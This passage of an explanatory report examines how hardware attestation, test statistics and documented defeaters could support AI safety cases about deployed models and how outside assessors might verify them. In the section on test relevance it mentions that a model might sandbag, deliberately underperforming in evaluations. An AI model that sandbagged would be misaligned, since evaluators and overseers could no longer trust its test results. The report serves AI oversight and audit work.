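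They also suggest running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each party can choose which attestation to trust. This makes a false result less likely but increases the risk of a leak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two platforms has an independent 5% chance of having been secretly broken by attackers. If the auditor requires both platforms to give the same score, attackers can falsify it only if they have broken both, and the chance of that is 0.25%. But both platforms hold the weights and the secret questions, so attackers who have broken either one can steal them, and the chance of that rises to 9.75%. A developer that fears theft more than a disputed score may refuse to use both platforms.

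### Everything else that affects the result

Nobody can list everything that might affect a model's behaviour. DeepMind's reviewers could not even tell whether the safety case covered only the weights or also the program that turns the model into an agent, its tools and its human overseers. The case also did not explain what would happen when DeepMind updated the model.

The reviewers drew up their own description, with 11 components in four layers. By their account, DeepMind's tests assessed only one of the 11, the language model itself. A description like this is a good starting point for deciding what to measure:

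| Layer | Components | What digests could identify |
|---|---|---|
| Human governance | The person who sets the task, the reviewer who approves the work | Nothing |
| Orchestration | Agent program, prompt assembly, memory | The programs and prompt templates, but memory changes with use |
| Inference | Language model | Weights and tokenizer |
| Control and execution | Access policy, tools, safety monitors, logging, incident response | The programs and policies, but not how staff respond to an alarm |

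The developer can either measure each listed component or argue that it doesn't affect the result. The list may be incomplete, but an outsider can read it and propose additions.

The MMLU scores above show how hard it can be to explain a difference. The enclave scored 51.4% and the GPU 58.9%. If nearly all 500 answers counted in both cases, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.514 × 0.486 / 500 + 0.589 × 0.411 / 500) ≈ 0.031

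or about 3.1 percentage points. The gap of 7.5 points is 2.4 times as large, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that big only about 2% of the time. By contrast, the 4-point gap between the two set-ups without an enclave is well within sampling error.

So the difference between the enclave and the GPU is probably real, but the enclave may not be the cause. Schnabl and colleagues attribute it to precision (4 bits against 16) and context size (how much text the model can take in at once). The two set-ups also used different serving programs. Precision may explain only a small part of the difference, because when the researchers counted only answers that the scoring program could read, a 4-bit copy scored 56.2% and an 8-bit copy 57.5%.

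The method of counting may explain more. Excluding the unreadable answers raises the enclave's score to 57.4%. The paper also gives 54.6% for the GPU without explaining how it relates to 58.9%. If 54.6% includes the unreadable answers and 58.9% excludes them, the like-for-like gaps are only 3.2 and 1.5 points, neither of which clearly exceeds sampling error. An auditor would need the scoring rule as well as the digests to settle this. Rounding differences between the two types of hardware could also account for part of the gap.

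### Whether the test bears on the risk

Attestation does not show whether a test is any good. In DeepMind's safety case, nine of the 11 tests of *situational awareness* (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) checked much the same thing: whether the model noticed that it had to edit a configuration file. The reviewers concluded that the results moderately supported the claim that the model did not reliably show the tested behaviour, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the ability in deployment. The model might also have *sandbagged*, or deliberately done badly. Attestation cannot detect this, because a sandbagging model has the same digest in the test and in use.

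Rare failures are also hard to measure. In the ToxicChat test, 500 prompts could not reliably distinguish a model with a 2% rate of toxic replies from one with a 4% rate, because the expected gap is less than two standard errors. Even if a model gave no harmful replies to 500 prompts, its true rate could be as high as 0.6% (at 95% confidence), or 6,000 harmful replies a day on a service that handles a million similar requests daily.

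DeepMind's reviewers write that engineers typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. Showing a probability that low by testing alone would take about three billion successful trials.

Every safety case that cites a test has to argue that the test is relevant, whether or not anyone attested it, so attestation doesn't create this burden. Attestation also makes later evidence easier to use. If customers report a harmful reply that carries the model's digest, the developer can tell which version produced it and which claims it contradicts.

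### The argument for servers A and B

Suppose an auditor collected server A's attestation report in March, with the weights and filter settings in it, and collects one from server B in June. The premises then fare differently for the two March results:

| Premise | The model fails nearly all hacking tasks, with the filter off | The filter blocks 98% of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Test on a known system | True, if the report also covers the test program | True, on the same condition |
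| Same digests | False for weights and firmware, but a signed quantisation record and a partial retest could fill the gap | False for weights, firmware and threshold |
| Genuine and current reports | Depends on who controls server B | Depends on who controls server B |
| Nothing else matters | The tools, time limit and number of attempts have to match | The filter program has to match |
| Relevant test | The tasks have to resemble real attacks | The requests have to resemble those that attackers send |

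For the hacking claim, a partial retest would support the assumption that the 4-bit copy is no more capable than the original, but it would not measure the copy's success rate very precisely. If the copy solves one of 30 tasks, its true success rate on tasks of that kind could still be as high as about 15% (at 95% confidence). The safety case should therefore specify the highest acceptable success rate.

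To replace the outdated 98% figure with one accurate to within one percentage point, the developer would need to test the model on about 750 harmful requests if the true rate is still near 98%, or about 3,500 if it has fallen to 90%.

### Adding up the doubts

To see how much confidence the hacking claim deserves, one can put a number on the doubt about each premise. Besides multiplying the confidence in each component of their cyber case, Barrett and colleagues tried adding the doubts. Addition works even if the components are not independent, because the chance that at least one premise is false can never exceed the sum of the separate chances:

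confidence ≥ 1 − (doubt 1 + doubt 2 + … + doubt 5)

Both methods gave nearly the same answer for their seven components, since seven doubts of 0.7% add up to 4.9%.

The doubts below are invented. They concern the hacking claim on server B in three situations:

| Premise | Developer's records only | With attestation | With attestation, after a key leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on a known system | 5% | 1% | 1% |
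| Same digests, or a justified difference | 10% | 3% | 3% |
| Genuine and current reports or records | 10% | 2% | 40% |
| Nothing else matters | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Relevant test | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| **Total doubt** | **45%** | **26%** | **64%** |
| **Confidence of at least** | **55%** | **74%** | **36%** |

With these numbers, attestation helps considerably. But even if it removed all doubt about the first three premises, the argument could not guarantee more than 80% confidence. To reach 95%, the developer would have to improve the test itself.

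The figure of 36% is a lower limit based on this one argument. Other evidence may also support the claim, so the figure does not mean that server B is probably dangerous. Barrett and colleagues found such numbers hard to estimate and thought that estimating them could improve a safety case more than the numbers themselves. A table like this at least shows which doubt to work on first, though Barrett and colleagues suggest also considering how likely each doubt is to prove justified and how much work it would take to resolve.

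### When a claim should reopen

A key leak is a defeater, but it does not show that the claim is false. The developer should respond in a fixed order:

1. Find every attestation report that the leaked key signed, and every claim that relies on one of them.
2. Mark those claims as unsupported and decide whether the service can continue in the meantime.
3. Look for evidence that doesn't depend on the key, such as recomputed replies, an inspection of the machine, or reports that an outsider had logged before the earliest possible date of the leak.
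4. Restore each claim with new evidence or withdraw it.

The first step takes minutes if the safety case includes an index that maps keys to reports and reports to claims. Without one, somebody has to read the whole safety case while the service keeps running.

Claims should expire even when nothing has leaked. DeepMind limited its safety case to immediate successors of the tested models within four months, but the reviewers object that it did not tie this limit to measurable criteria. They want a safety case to state the model version, deployment context and capability level beyond which it no longer holds, and to name the events that require a new assessment.

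Attestation could trigger some of those reassessments automatically. The claim about server B might lapse if the digest of the weights changes, the filter threshold exceeds the permitted value, or the manufacturer revokes the machine's certificate. But if someone publishes a better way to draw out a model's hacking ability, the March test may have underestimated the model even though every digest on server B stays the same. The claim therefore also needs an expiry date.

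### What an outside assessor can obtain

Customers of the largest model services cannot yet carry out most of these checks. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, examined the public documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock as it stood on 22 May 2026:

| What an assessor might want | What the four services offered |
|---|---|
| Proof that a model ran in attested hardware | None through their model interfaces, although Google and Amazon sell such hardware separately |
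| A hardware-backed certificate that links a reply to the weights | None |
| Signed test results | Amazon, Google and OpenAI had evaluation tools, but none signed the results |
| Signed records of a model's reasoning | Anthropic and Google sign some intermediate reasoning so that their own services can detect changes to it |
| Where the model ran | Amazon, Anthropic and Google provide some information about the region, but not proof of which machine ran the model |

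An assessor with a contract might get more than the public products provide. Some services, such as Cohere's and Tinfoil's, already give customers attestation reports.

Ansari estimates that the large services could offer attested inference within two or three years if a regulator required it, because the technology already exists, though the companies have not built it into their products. That seems plausible for a cooperative company. But Ansari also finds that none of the 20 governance mechanisms in the study is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. One person assigned the ratings, and a second checked seven of them and agreed with five.

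### What developers must document

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives the company's own reading of its legal duties in California and the EU, and does not mention remote attestation. Under the framework, OpenAI assesses a model's risks, documents the results in a model report, and records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. That record has to include foreseeable conditions under which the justification "may no longer hold", which are similar to defeaters in a safety case. OpenAI could include a changed digest or a leaked signing key among these conditions.

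For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI commits to updating the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the basis for accepting the risk. Its examples are further training that changes a model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that increase the risk, and serious incidents. A weaker filter is not among the examples but could also qualify. OpenAI also checks every six months whether its most capable models need a new report, but it considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed. Raising Server B's threshold to 0.7 could therefore fail to trigger an update at that check, because it does not change the model's capabilities.

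Under the framework, OpenAI also "may" seek input from independent evaluators but doesn't have to. It commits to outside audits and certification of its information security, but not to outside checks of whether the deployed model matches the tested one. An assessor who wanted server B's attestation reports would have to negotiate for them.
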